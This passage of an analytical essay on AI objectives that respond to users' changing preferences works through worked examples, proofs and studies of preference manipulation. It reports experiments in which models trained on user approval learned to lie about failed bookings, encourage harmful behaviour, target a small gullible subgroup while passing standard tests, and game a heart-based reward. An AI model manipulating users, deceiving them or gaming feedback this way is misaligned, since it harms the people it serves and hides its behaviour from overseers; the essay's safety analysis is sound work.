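Perhaps the idea would work with a different value of λ. A designer could look for a weight large enough to stop the system from making people miserable but too small to make manipulation worthwhile.

Derek's case sets the lower limit on λ, the weight given to his later self's satisfaction. When only plans A and B are available, the system compares leaving him alone, worth 0, with full-time poetry, worth 10 − 10λ. It leaves him alone only if λ is above 1, so his later self has to count for more than his starting self. But when all five plans are available, the system chooses persuasion at any λ above 0.1. A designer who doesn't know which plans the system will discover can't tell which threshold applies.

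Starting Derek hardly minds being persuaded, which may make the example look too easy. Bob, the man whose AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist, minds a great deal. Let the satisfaction term in his case be λ times the real-time total. Over ten steps, leaving him alone earns 100 from his starting preferences and 100 in real time. Influencing him throughout earns −1,000 and 800. Influence therefore wins when

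−1,000 + 800λ > 100 + 100λ,

or when λ is above about 1.57. Bob's objection puts a price on converting him, and a large enough weight on his later approval pays it.

The value of λ above which the system converts Bob also depends on how long the system runs. Over H steps, with H at least 3, this threshold is 11H/(9H − 20). It is about 4.7 for three steps, 1.57 for ten and 1.38 for twenty, and it falls towards 1.22 as the horizon grows. With λ at 1.5, the system would leave Bob alone over ten steps and convert him over twenty. If the satisfaction term uses the final Bob's evaluation on every step, the threshold is 1.22 even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues say that scoring by the final self alone gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people, because it ignores the evaluations of earlier selves.

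With these numbers, a weight between 1 and 1.22 would protect both men. But suppose the influenced Bob is a more fervent believer and scores each step of influence 400 instead of 100. The real-time total for influence rises to −100 + 9 × 400 = 3,500, so over ten steps Bob now needs a weight below about 0.32. Derek still needs one above 1, so no single weight protects both men. The designer can't rule this out in advance, because how fervent Bob becomes may depend on what the system shows him.

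The Zero-One Rule, which puts every self's scores on the same scale from 0 to 1, would stop a system from gaining by making people's approval stronger, but the system could still gain by changing which life they approve of. The rule helps Derek somewhat. Applied to his five plans, it makes B worth 1, C worth 0.8 + 0.83λ and E worth 0.7 + λ. Persuasion (plan C) still wins when λ is between 0.24 and 0.6, but above 0.6 the system picks E, the plan with wide study. C loses there only because contented Derek would rather have had plan B, and so gives C less than full marks. If the persuasion were a little more thorough and made C his favourite, C would be worth 0.8 + λ and would beat E at every weight.

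### Why responding to later preferences rewards changing them

These failures have a common cause, and no cleverer formula for combining the scores would avoid it. Let U(z, θ) be the score that an objective gives when event z happens and the person ends up in preference state θ. Call the objective responsive if, for some pair of events x and y and some pair of states θ₁ and θ₂, it prefers x when the later self is θ₁ and y when the later self is θ₂:

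U(x, θ₁) > U(y, θ₁) and U(y, θ₂) > U(x, θ₂).

This is the least one could ask of an objective that takes later selves into account, because otherwise their preferences never reverse a choice. It has an unwelcome consequence:

1. Suppose that neither event's score depended on which of the two selves came about, so that U(x, θ₁) = U(x, θ₂) and U(y, θ₁) = U(y, θ₂).
2. Then U(x, θ₁) > U(y, θ₁) = U(y, θ₂) > U(x, θ₂) = U(x, θ₁), and a number would be greater than itself.
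3. So at least one of the events has a different score under θ₁ than under θ₂. Call that event z.
4. Now take an environment in which z will happen whatever the system does. The system's only choice is between two actions that the objective scores alike, one leading to θ₁ and the other to θ₂.
5. The best policy produces whichever self makes U(z, θ) higher. The events are the same in both cases, so the system gains by changing the preference itself.

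The proof covers any objective that assigns one fixed number to each combination of event and later self, including sums, averages, products and frustration penalties. A designer could subtract a correction for each self to keep the system from scoring higher with contented people than with discontented ones, but this can equalize the two selves' scores for x or for y, not for both.

An objective can also reward influencing the later self while giving that self's satisfaction too little weight to do him any good. If λ = 0.05 and Derek's assistant can choose only between leaving him alone and full-time poetry, poetry wins by 9.5 to 0 because the satisfaction term is too weak to spare him. If the assistant can also persuade him to be content with full-time poetry, and doing so lowers the starting score by 0.1, that plan is worth 9.9 + 0.05 × 12 = 10.5 and wins. Keeping λ low therefore doesn't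 protect Derek from persuasion when persuading him lowers the starting score only slightly.

### Earlier versions of the result

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points to work from 2022 that formalised the underlying idea for recommender systems, which can gain by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues had treated it more generally in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), where they studied an agent that learns what its reward function should be while trying to maximise it.

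They illustrate the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. Becoming a banker is easy and worth 10 by the banker's reward function, while becoming a doctor is hard and worth 1 by the doctor's. The child adopts whichever career the parent names. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking and chooses the reward function by choosing whom to ask.

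Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's policy can shift the reward function it expects to end up with. An "uninfluenceable" process depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. The agent then does worse than it could have according to every reward function it might have learned. In the career example, suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point under both functions. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9 points rather than 1. Plan C has a milder form of this defect, since both of the selves that its score depends on would have preferred plan B.

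A weaker property, "unriggable", requires only that the expected reward function stays the same whatever the agent does. This still leaves room for manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. It is meant to be rewarded for winning with the colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of ending up with either function is still one half, so the swap isn't rigging in the technical sense. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

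The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid, with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. Both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. An ordinary agent learned not to ask, because its reward then stayed an even mixture of the two functions. It went for the money and scored 4.9 by that mixture, but −0.1 by the doctor's function. A comparison agent, scored by what the mother would have said under a default policy, went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. An assistant with a satisfaction term could have a similar incentive to avoid conversations in which its user might discover that they are unhappy.

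Using the answer the agent would have received under a default policy makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope had the agent never been switched on. For Derek, this would mean scoring his life by the preferences he would have had without the assistant, and disillusioned Derek's complaints would again have no effect on the score. But the researchers acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable".

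### How much the proof rules out

The proof constructs one environment in which the system scores higher by influencing the person's preferences, but it doesn't show that such environments are common. Influence may take too many resources, or people's preferences may not change in the required direction. A satisfaction term could then do more good than harm.

Carroll and colleagues prove a result about real-time scoring for a person with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than the best it can earn without it, real-time scoring favors the change over a long enough horizon, because the system has time to recover any reward it loses at first. Satisfaction terms therefore look riskiest for assistants that plan over months or years, whose users are also the most likely to change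 anyway.

The proof also assumes that the system can choose between θ₁ and θ₂, which isn't always true. If Derek's temperament already determines whether he would enjoy a writer's life, his later score reflects a fact that the system can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. The objective can then take account of what Derek learns about himself without rewarding persuasion. But it is hard to distinguish this case from one in which the system has changed his tastes.

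Finally, the argument applies only to systems that maximise a single fixed objective, and some decision rules do not. One exception is the adjustment in utility indifference, which makes an agent neutral about its shutdown button. It is recalculated from what the agent could expect in each situation, so no fixed table of scores for events and selves can represent it. Another is Everitt and colleagues' agent, which plans as though its present reward function would last. It therefore has no reason to seek or resist a correction, but follows one once a user makes it. Under both rules, the agent responds to a change without being rewarded for it, though each rule has the gaps already described.

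### Training on users' approval

Language models already learn from people's approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses after reading them. By then, a response may have affected how its reader judges it. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken the standard method to scoring by the final self, and suggest this may help explain why models flatter people or hide information from them.

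*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic, meaning that they affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. If the people giving feedback tend to favour responses that accept their premises, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and training against it can produce more agreement than the original data contained. The researchers measured how strongly various reward models favoured agreement, and found that this predicted which way the trained models' behaviour would drift. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for well-being, adds that such training teaches models to confuse emotional support with endorsing the user's beliefs.

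The most detailed experiment on training for users' own approval comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the responses. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards behaviour that had earned a thumbs-up and away from behaviour that had earned a thumbs-down, and then repeated the process. The experiment drew on about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

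- Users talked to a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as drug use, and approved if it encouraged them.
- Users asked for a booking that was bound to fail, and couldn't see that it had failed unless the chatbot told them.
- Users were undecided about trying something harmful, and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

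At first, the model behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to agree with extreme political views. With undecided users, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice and made those users much more likely to choose it. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful under the same training.

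Only some of this resembles what happened to Derek. The therapy and political chatbots mostly flattered users' existing wants and opinions, and the booking chatbot misled people about events. The undecided users are the closest parallel, because the model steered them into a position from which they would rate it more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over as many as ten was too unstable to show whether more turns make manipulation worse. They also designed the simulated users to approve of harmful behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward it.

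A model may learn to give harmful encouragement even when few users approve of it. In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise them from their background and gave everyone else sound advice. This still happened when the background descriptions no longer said that these users were gullible. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A designer who checked average satisfaction, or sampled a few hundred conversations, could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

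The attempted remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking experiment, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to win approval by talking users out of wanting to travel. For instance, it asked whether they were sure about New York in such weather.

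Evidence from real conversations suggests that this kind of feedback exists outside simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the potential to disempower users, roughly by weakening their hold on their own beliefs, values or actions. For every type of disempowerment studied, conversations where that potential was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. Users gave these ratings at the time, and some may have changed their minds later. But these are the ratings a developer would have available, and the paper warns against using them to train preference models.

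In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested something close to a satisfaction term on the public. They trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would respond to a message with a heart, which happened for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a larger model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as judged by paid annotators, and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

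| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes came from the reward model, which had learned to predict hearts after farewells because people often add a heart at the end of a conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to users who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one without. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

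These results are less alarming than the simulations. At a weight of 0.1, users responded more warmly, the loss in helpfulness was small, and Han and colleagues saw no repetitive farewells. A modest satisfaction term may therefore be workable, but the experiment didn't measure whether users' preferences moved. The reward model also judged one reply at a time from past reactions, so the chatbot had little opportunity to raise its score by changing anyone over weeks. The researchers chose the weight by trying several and looking for visible misbehaviour, which would have missed a model that misbehaved with one user in fifty. For future versions, they suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply reaches a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the scores together.

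## Penalising how far preferences move

A designer can also try to protect the later self without rewarding that self's approval. The system keeps the starting self's score but pays for moving the person's preferences:

starting self's score − μ × distance between later preferences and a baseline.

The weight μ is zero or more. This shift penalty does not reward contentment, so the system no longer gains by talking Derek into enjoying a life he would otherwise hate. No one has to rank his possible outlooks from best to worst either, a task designers hoped to avoid when they froze preferences.

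To use the penalty, a designer needs a model of how the person's preferences respond to what the system does, a way to measure the distance between two states of mind, a baseline to measure from, and a value for μ.

### Derek's plans under a shift penalty

Each of the five plans for Derek can be counted as a shift of 1 if it changes his outlook and 0 if it doesn't. Full-time poetry (plan B) is then worth 10 − μ, poetry with persuasion (C) 8 − μ, and poetry with wide study (E) 7 − μ. Part-time poetry (D) stays at 6 and leaving him alone (A) at 0.

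The system picks B when μ is below 4, which leaves Derek miserable, and D when μ is above 4. It never picks C, which is an improvement on the satisfaction term. But it never picks E either, because E always scores 3 points below B and falls below D once μ passes 1. All four versions of Derek prefer E to D, the starting self by 7 to 6 and the broadened self by 8 to 5.

The switch at μ = 4 is abrupt. A designer might start with a high weight and lower it until the system becomes useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this procedure can lead straight from a system that does nothing to an unsafe one, because the range of useful weights may be very small. In Derek's case, nothing changes as the designer lowers μ from 10 to 4.1, but at 3.9 the system makes him wretched.

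The distance measure causes the problem with plan E because it counts a broader outlook as just as large a change as disillusionment. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more but harmless waste. Changing the weight on the penalty does not correct this.

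Plan E could come out ahead under a finer measure, but only if the broadening counted as a much smaller change than the one B causes. If E shifts Derek by e and B shifts him by 1, E beats B when μ is above 3/(1 − e) and beats D when μ is below 1/e. Both can hold only if e is less than a quarter. A designer who sets e that low because broadening seems benign is ranking outlooks, not only measuring how far preferences move.

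One measure from research on side effects distinguishes between changes without such a ranking. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare how easily an agent can reach every possible state from its current state and from the baseline. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't count. Their agents pushed boxes and moved vases, but one could apply the idea to outlooks. Wide study might then incur no penalty if Derek could still return to any of his old interests, while a lasting disgust with books would incur a large one. However, "reachable" means reachable by the agent's best efforts, so a person whom the system could talk into any outlook would count as having lost nothing.

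### Estimating shifts from what people click

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worked out all the parts of such a penalty for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted to predict, before a recommender was released, how it would affect its users.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers inferred them from users' choices. At each step, the recommender shows a list of items and the user picks one. A neural network estimates the user's next preferences from the history of lists and choices. A fixed formula, the choice model, converts those preferences and the next list into a probability for each item. The researchers trained the network until these probabilities matched what users picked. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had it choose a list, drew a simulated choice, added both to the history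 and repeated the process. Other networks inferred a user's initial preferences from the history and predicted how they would have changed under a different recommender.

The researchers had to assume the choice model. They think some such assumption is almost unavoidable, because otherwise it is too hard to separate what people want from how they choose. Their estimates held up when the choice model was moderately wrong, but got worse as the error grew.

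They then defined "safe shifts", changes they trusted not to be especially harmful. One candidate, which they call very crude, was no change from the initial preferences. The other was the "natural" course of a person's preferences, ideally how they would change if the person had access to all content and could take it all in. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers used a recommender that picks items at random. Random picks are not quite neutral, since even random articles changed tastes in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation.

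Their distance measure compares two valuations of the items that the user chose:

Σ (value by the user's actual preferences − value by the safe preferences).

The penalty therefore measures how much more the user now values those items than they would have on the safe course. Engagement minus the penalty simplifies to a weighted sum of three scores for the same choices, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally.

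They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users' preferences began near 130°, and users tended to adopt tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with preferences near 80°, and especially near 270°, chose more predictably, so a recommender could earn more engagement from them. With random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80°. A long-horizon system trained only on engagement drove them to 270°, and a short-sighted one pushed them the same way less strongly. The table gives average totals for each type of system, where "penalised" means trained on the three-part sum.

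| Who scores the choices | Short-sighted, unpenalised | Long-horizon, unpenalised | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system got the most engagement, by showing people things they would initially have found worthless. With the penalty, it kept users much closer to both safe courses but lost about 30% of its engagement, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight. The penalised system's high sum is weak evidence of success, because it was trained to maximise that sum. The penalised short-sighted system also improved, though the researchers found its behaviour somewhat arbitrary, since it optimised the sum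 one step at a time.

Those systems learned directly from the simulated users. When the researchers instead trained long-horizon systems on the network's forecasts, the true sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The network's estimates were 7.17 and 15.15. These ranked the systems correctly, but the estimate for the worse one was more than twice its true sum, so a designer who released any system scoring above a fixed threshold could have released that one.

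The researchers tested all of this in a simulation, which they built so that a long-horizon system would gain by manipulating people. They acknowledge that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The training data also helped, because in half of the data the recommender made the random recommender's choice 80% of the time. A commercial platform may have few records like that.

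A designer also can't simply move the 2022 distance measure into a starting-preference objective. Full-time poetry (B) scores −10 with disillusioned Derek and 10 with his starting self, so the "distance" is −20 and the plan is worth 10 + 20μ, which means the system would be rewarded for making him miserable. If the designer ignores the minus sign, B is worth 10 − 20μ, C 8 − 2μ, E 7 − μ and D 6. C, the persuasion plan, then scores highest whenever μ is between about 0.11 and 1, because persuading Derek brings the two selves' scores closer together. Measuring distance in approval therefore restores the reward for producing approval.

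### A budget instead of a price

*Constructive Alignment* would limit influence instead of charging for it. Its "bounded influence" rule compares the system's policy with a reference policy. For each step t, let Δ(t) be the distance between the person's average preferences under the two policies. The system may use its policy only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

B is a budget for the whole period and δ is a cap at each step. As written, the cap limits how far the person may be from the reference course at any one time, although it is supposed to limit the speed of change. Early changes also use more of the budget than late ones. If B is 5, a lasting shift of 0.5 uses it up in ten steps, while the same shift in the last step uses only 0.5. Because the rule compares averages, a system could be equally likely to make someone much more devout or much less, and Δ would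 stay at zero.

The rule doesn't penalise influence within its limits, so the system will make whichever permitted changes raise its score most. Derek's assistant chooses full-time poetry if the rule permits a shift of 1. Otherwise it chooses part-time poetry, again over plan E.

The paper presents bounded influence as part of a formal sketch and reports no experiments. It does not specify the distance measure, the two limits or the reference policy. For many systems the reference might be minimal intervention, but for an educational system it might be a human tutor.

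### Three baselines for a man losing interest in poetry

So far, Derek would have kept his outlook if left alone. Suppose instead that he resembles the man in Parfit's original story, whose wish to be a poet fades. Derek's interest is 1 today and would fall to 0 within a year even without his assistant's influence. The choice of baseline now makes a large difference, and research on physical side effects shows how.

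Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small restaurant where an agent walked to a goal while a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. They penalised the agent for changes from the starting state. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt. On a scale from 0 for removing the dish to 1 for leaving it alone, agents with the relative-reachability penalty scored 0 and agents with no penalty scored 0.8.

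Derek's fading interest is like the sushi. If his assistant does nothing, it incurs a penalty of μ for every period after his interest has gone. It can avoid this by keeping him keen, perhaps by praising everything he writes and steering him away from other hobbies. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines such an "interference incentive" exactly. The test removes the reward for the task, so that only the penalty remains. If some policy then does better than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, the penalty creates an interference incentive. It creates one here, because keeping Derek keen incurs no penalty, while leaving him alone incurs μ per period once his interest has gone.

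**The no-action course.** The designer could instead compare Derek at each moment with how he would have been by then if the assistant had done nothing from the start. The assistant then incurs no penalty for leaving him alone, so it loses the incentive to interfere.

But suppose that while helping Derek with his poems, the assistant introduces him to a writing group. He loves it, his interest stays at 1, and he is glad that it did. Without the assistant, he would have lost interest by then, so the assistant incurs a penalty of μ in every period until it puts him off poetry. Researchers call undoing an effect in this way offsetting. In another of the 2018 simulations, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

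When preferences change partly by chance, the penalty can also give the assistant an incentive to make a likely change certain. Suppose Derek has a 60% chance of losing interest if left alone, and the assistant compares him with a separately simulated Derek for whom it takes no action. If it leaves the real Derek alone, the two disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If it makes sure that he loses interest, they disagree only 40% of the time. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of particular courses of events, which would remove this incentive.

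A stepwise baseline is what Derek would be like if the assistant had acted as it did until now and then done nothing in the latest step. Once the writing group has revived his interest, that interest becomes part of the baseline. The assistant is penalised for the change once and has no reason to reverse it. In the 2018 experiments, this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting.

The penalty can miss slow effects, however. Suppose the assistant signs Derek up for three years of public readings, which will make him loathe poetry instead of drifting away from it. On the day it signs him up, his preferences are the same as if it had done nothing that day. When the loathing later sets in, it would do so whether or not the assistant did anything in that step, so the penalty is zero at every step.

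The usual remedy is to predict what each action will lead to if the assistant does nothing more, and to penalise the delayed effect immediately. The assistant would then receive the penalty for Derek's loathing on the day it booked the readings. But the penalty would be the same whether or not it later cancelled them, so it would have no reason to cancel. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this in their 2020 paper with an agent that opens a door on its way to the shops. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, so it gains nothing by closing the door afterwards.

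A stepwise penalty also applies only once to a change in preferences, even though the change may keep raising the score in later periods. In the original five plans, full-time poetry scores 4 points a period more than part-time poetry by Derek's starting preferences. If the penalty μ applies only once, full-time poetry wins over H periods whenever 4H exceeds μ. A weight of 10 would protect Derek if it applied in every period, but if it applies only once, it fails to protect him when the plan runs for three periods or more.

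In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Flo describes a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Offsetting is bad if it undoes the purpose of the task, as with the vase on the belt, and good if it undoes only a means to that purpose, as with closing the door. One proposed solution is to measure from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, such as for every moment the vase remains intact. Applying this to Derek would require someone to decide whether his revived interest was part of the assistant's purpose.

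The last two baselines also assume that "doing nothing" is a clear and harmless option. Lindner and colleagues point out that this assumption is false for a system driving a car on a motorway. Similarly, someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for a year may change a lot if it stops replying.

### A reason to hold people still

With any of these baselines, the penalty means the system is no longer indifferent to Derek's later preferences, because its score now depends on how close they are to the baseline. The system therefore has a control incentive over those preferences even when they affect nothing else.

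In a sixth plan, the assistant keeps Derek writing poetry full-time and stops him from becoming disillusioned by flattering every draft and keeping him away from friends who have other careers. If his starting self scores this plan 9 and his outlook never changes, the plan is worth 9 at any μ and wins as soon as μ passes 1. The penalty, which was meant to spare Derek a harmful change, then leads the assistant to isolate him.

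The penalty provides this control but gives no weight to what the later self prefers. It depends on which outlook Derek has, but not on what he prefers under that outlook, so it never changes how the system ranks two events. If he becomes permanently disillusioned, the system incurs the same penalty whatever it does next, and it still scores poetry 10 points above his old life. A satisfaction term at least gives the system some reason to respond when he complains.

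Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper uses the term "reward lock-in" for when a system entrenches the preferences people had when it learned them. Starting-preference scoring can cause this even without a penalty. A system that first meets Bob when he is a conspiracy theorist will convert him back if he happens to recover. Periodically updating the learned preferences may not help, because if the system has kept Bob in his beliefs, he will ask for more of the same. A penalty measured from his starting preferences adds another reason to reconvert him, because it penalises his recovery. In the 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues also warn that blindly minimising distance from the initial preferences would lead to a system that tries to keep people's preferences static, which they don't want.

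### The case for erring on the side of too little change

The 2022 penalty was deliberately cautious. Carroll and colleagues admit that no list of safe shifts will be complete and that their method will penalise some harmless systems. But they reason that if nobody knows which changes are good, staying near a few trusted ones should at least prevent the worst outcomes. Derek's plans support this. When μ is above 4, he misses plan E and gets part-time poetry, which all four Dereks still prefer to being left alone, whereas when μ is below 4, he spends his life at −10.

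The penalty can even guarantee the later self some protection. Suppose that Derek's preferences would stay put if the assistant did nothing, and that the designer measures distance from there. Let S be the starting self's score for a plan, S₀ that self's score for being left alone, and d the shift that the plan causes. Suppose also that a shift of one unit can't change his score for any plan by more than L. Then:

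1. The system picks a plan over inaction only if S − μd ≥ S₀.
2. The later self's score for the plan is at least S − Ld.
3. Together, these put the later self's score at S₀ + (μ − L)d or higher.

If μ is at least L, the later self therefore rates the chosen plan at least as highly as the starting self rated being left alone. With Derek's numbers, L is 20, because his score for full-time poetry falls from 10 to −10 over a shift of 1. The penalty protects his later self without rewarding the system for pleasing him.

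This is the best argument for a shift penalty, but it depends on knowing L. If a system can make people more fervent or more miserable than the designer foresaw, L is larger than the designer assumed. The guarantee also does little for someone whose life is going badly, since S₀ may be very low. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a no-intervention baseline suits preventing manipulation but not cases such as addiction, where leaving someone on their present course may do more harm than changing it. Lindner and colleagues object more generally that impact penalties discourage good side effects as well as bad ones.

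Designers could avoid some of these problems by using the distance as a warning. The 2022 paper suggests flagging any recommender that would move users' preferences far from the safe shifts, so that people can investigate before releasing it. Lindner and colleagues similarly propose that a large penalty could prompt a request for feedback from the designer. A false alarm would take up a reviewer's time, but plan E could still go ahead if the reviewer approved it.

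### Requiring preferences to follow their natural course

The strictest version forbids any influence on the person's preferences. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider a rule that permits a policy only if it leaves every possible course of those preferences exactly as likely as if the system had done nothing. The system then picks the permitted policy with the highest real-time score. The reasoning is that real-time scoring is dangerous only because a system can change the people doing the scoring, so once that is ruled out, each moment can safely be scored by the preferences the person has at the time.

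This works well for the poet whose interest fades. The assistant can help with his poems while he wants to write them, as long as its help doesn't prolong his interest, and it stops when he no longer cares. Neither scoring by his starting preferences nor penalising shifts in them would make it stop.

The rule leaves a gap because it compares only the probabilities of preferences. Suppose Derek is equally likely to end up preferring the city or the countryside, and his employer will toss a coin to decide where to post him. Without interference, he has an even chance of liking his posting. After the toss, a system could shape his taste to match the posting. Each taste would still have a probability of one half, so the system would satisfy the rule, and Derek would always like his posting. The agent in Armstrong and colleagues' chess example swapped its reward functions in the same way.

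The larger drawback is that the rule makes systems less useful. Carroll and colleagues find that in most of their examples, it leaves inaction as the only optimal policy. It protects Bob from conspiracy theories, but it also stops Diana's trainer from ever encouraging her to exercise. Derek can have part-time poetry but not wide study, even though every version of him would prefer wide study. A tutor that gives a pupil a love of chemistry breaks the rule, as does a therapy chatbot that helps someone think better of themselves. Carroll and colleagues note that such influence may be the main reason for building these systems. Because the probabilities must match exactly, the rule forbids even a conversation that makes a change of mind very slightly more likely. A designer who wanted to allow a little leeway would again need a distance measure and a limit.

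## Ways to protect later selves without paying for their approval

A satisfaction term rewards a system for producing approval because the score depends on which later self comes about. Some designs remove that dependence by taking into account the preferences of possible later selves, whether or not those selves ever exist. Others limit how the system may influence people and do not score the result. Each design can be checked against Everitt and colleagues' two conditions for an instrumental goal. The system must be able to change the person's preferences, and the change must raise its score.

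### Judging by who the person would have become

Starting-preference scoring makes no allowance for growing up. An assistant that met its user at fourteen would still be serving a fourteen-year-old's tastes when the user was thirty. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider natural-shifts reward, which scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no action) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

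If the user had a 30% chance of coming to love opera by thirty, an opera lover's preferences supply 30% of that year's score.

The system's actions do not affect these probabilities, so changing the person's actual preferences does not directly raise its score. This objective is therefore as indifferent to later preferences as the starting-preference objective. Under both, the system can still raise its score indirectly by changing the person's preferences in ways that change their behaviour. Left alone, Charlie would have kept wanting two units of water a day, so a natural-shifts system also frightens him into drinking them.

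The design protects later selves who were likely to exist in any case. If Derek would have kept his ambition anyway, the system uses his starting self's scores and picks full-time poetry (plan B). His misery doesn't count, because the disillusioned Derek exists only as a result of the plan. Now suppose he had a probability q of becoming disillusioned without any help, and would otherwise have stayed the same. Plan B then scores 10 − 20q and poetry with wide study (plan E) scores 7 − 5q, so the system picks E once q exceeds one in five.

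This objective does not protect later selves that the system creates, even happy ones. Suppose that, because of the assistant, a writing group has revived Derek's fading interest in poetry. The objective still scores any further help with his poems as an uninterested Derek would, because he would have lost interest without the assistant. The system has no reason to put him off poetry, as it might under a shift penalty, but it also has no reason to keep helping him. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that this objective forgoes any improvement in people's preferences beyond their natural course.

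The point from which the natural course is predicted matters too. Carroll and colleagues also examine systems that replan at every step and predict the natural course from the person's current state. Suppose such a system starts operating when Bob already believes in conspiracy theories. One step of inaction would return him to his natural state, but at the current step he is still a believer and scores influence at +100. The system therefore shows him another conspiracy theory, which keeps him a believer, and the same calculation repeats at the next step. Bob never returns to his natural state, so his natural preferences are never used to score the influence.

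### A fixed panel of possible selves

Designers could also list the sets of preferences a person might come to have and give each one a weight before the system starts. The system would then score every event by each set and maximise the weighted average. Since it cannot alter the weights, it again gains nothing directly by changing the person.

In Carroll and colleagues' terms, a fixed mixture of this kind is a "privileged reward", a single reward function that designers choose as the standard for everything, even if no actual person could hold it. The same category includes much more ambitious proposals. The philosopher Roderick Firth suggested in 1952 that we judge things as an ideal observer would, who he thought would have to be omniscient. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) appeals to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A panel is less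 demanding because designers can fill it with recognisable people.

Here is what two panels make of Derek's five plans.

| Plan | Equal weights on all four selves | Half starting self, half contented self |
|---|---|---|
| A: leave him alone | 0 | 0 |
| B: full-time poetry | 2.5 | 11 |
| C: poetry plus persuasion to be content | 1.75 | 9 |
| D: part-time poetry | 4.25 | 5.5 |
| E: poetry with wide study | 5.75 | 6.5 |

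With equal weights, E wins by a wide margin. The disillusioned self's scores count even though E would never produce him, and his −10 for B lowers B's average. The result doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If the Zero-One Rule first puts every self's scores between 0 and 1, E averages 0.80, D 0.67 and B 0.52.

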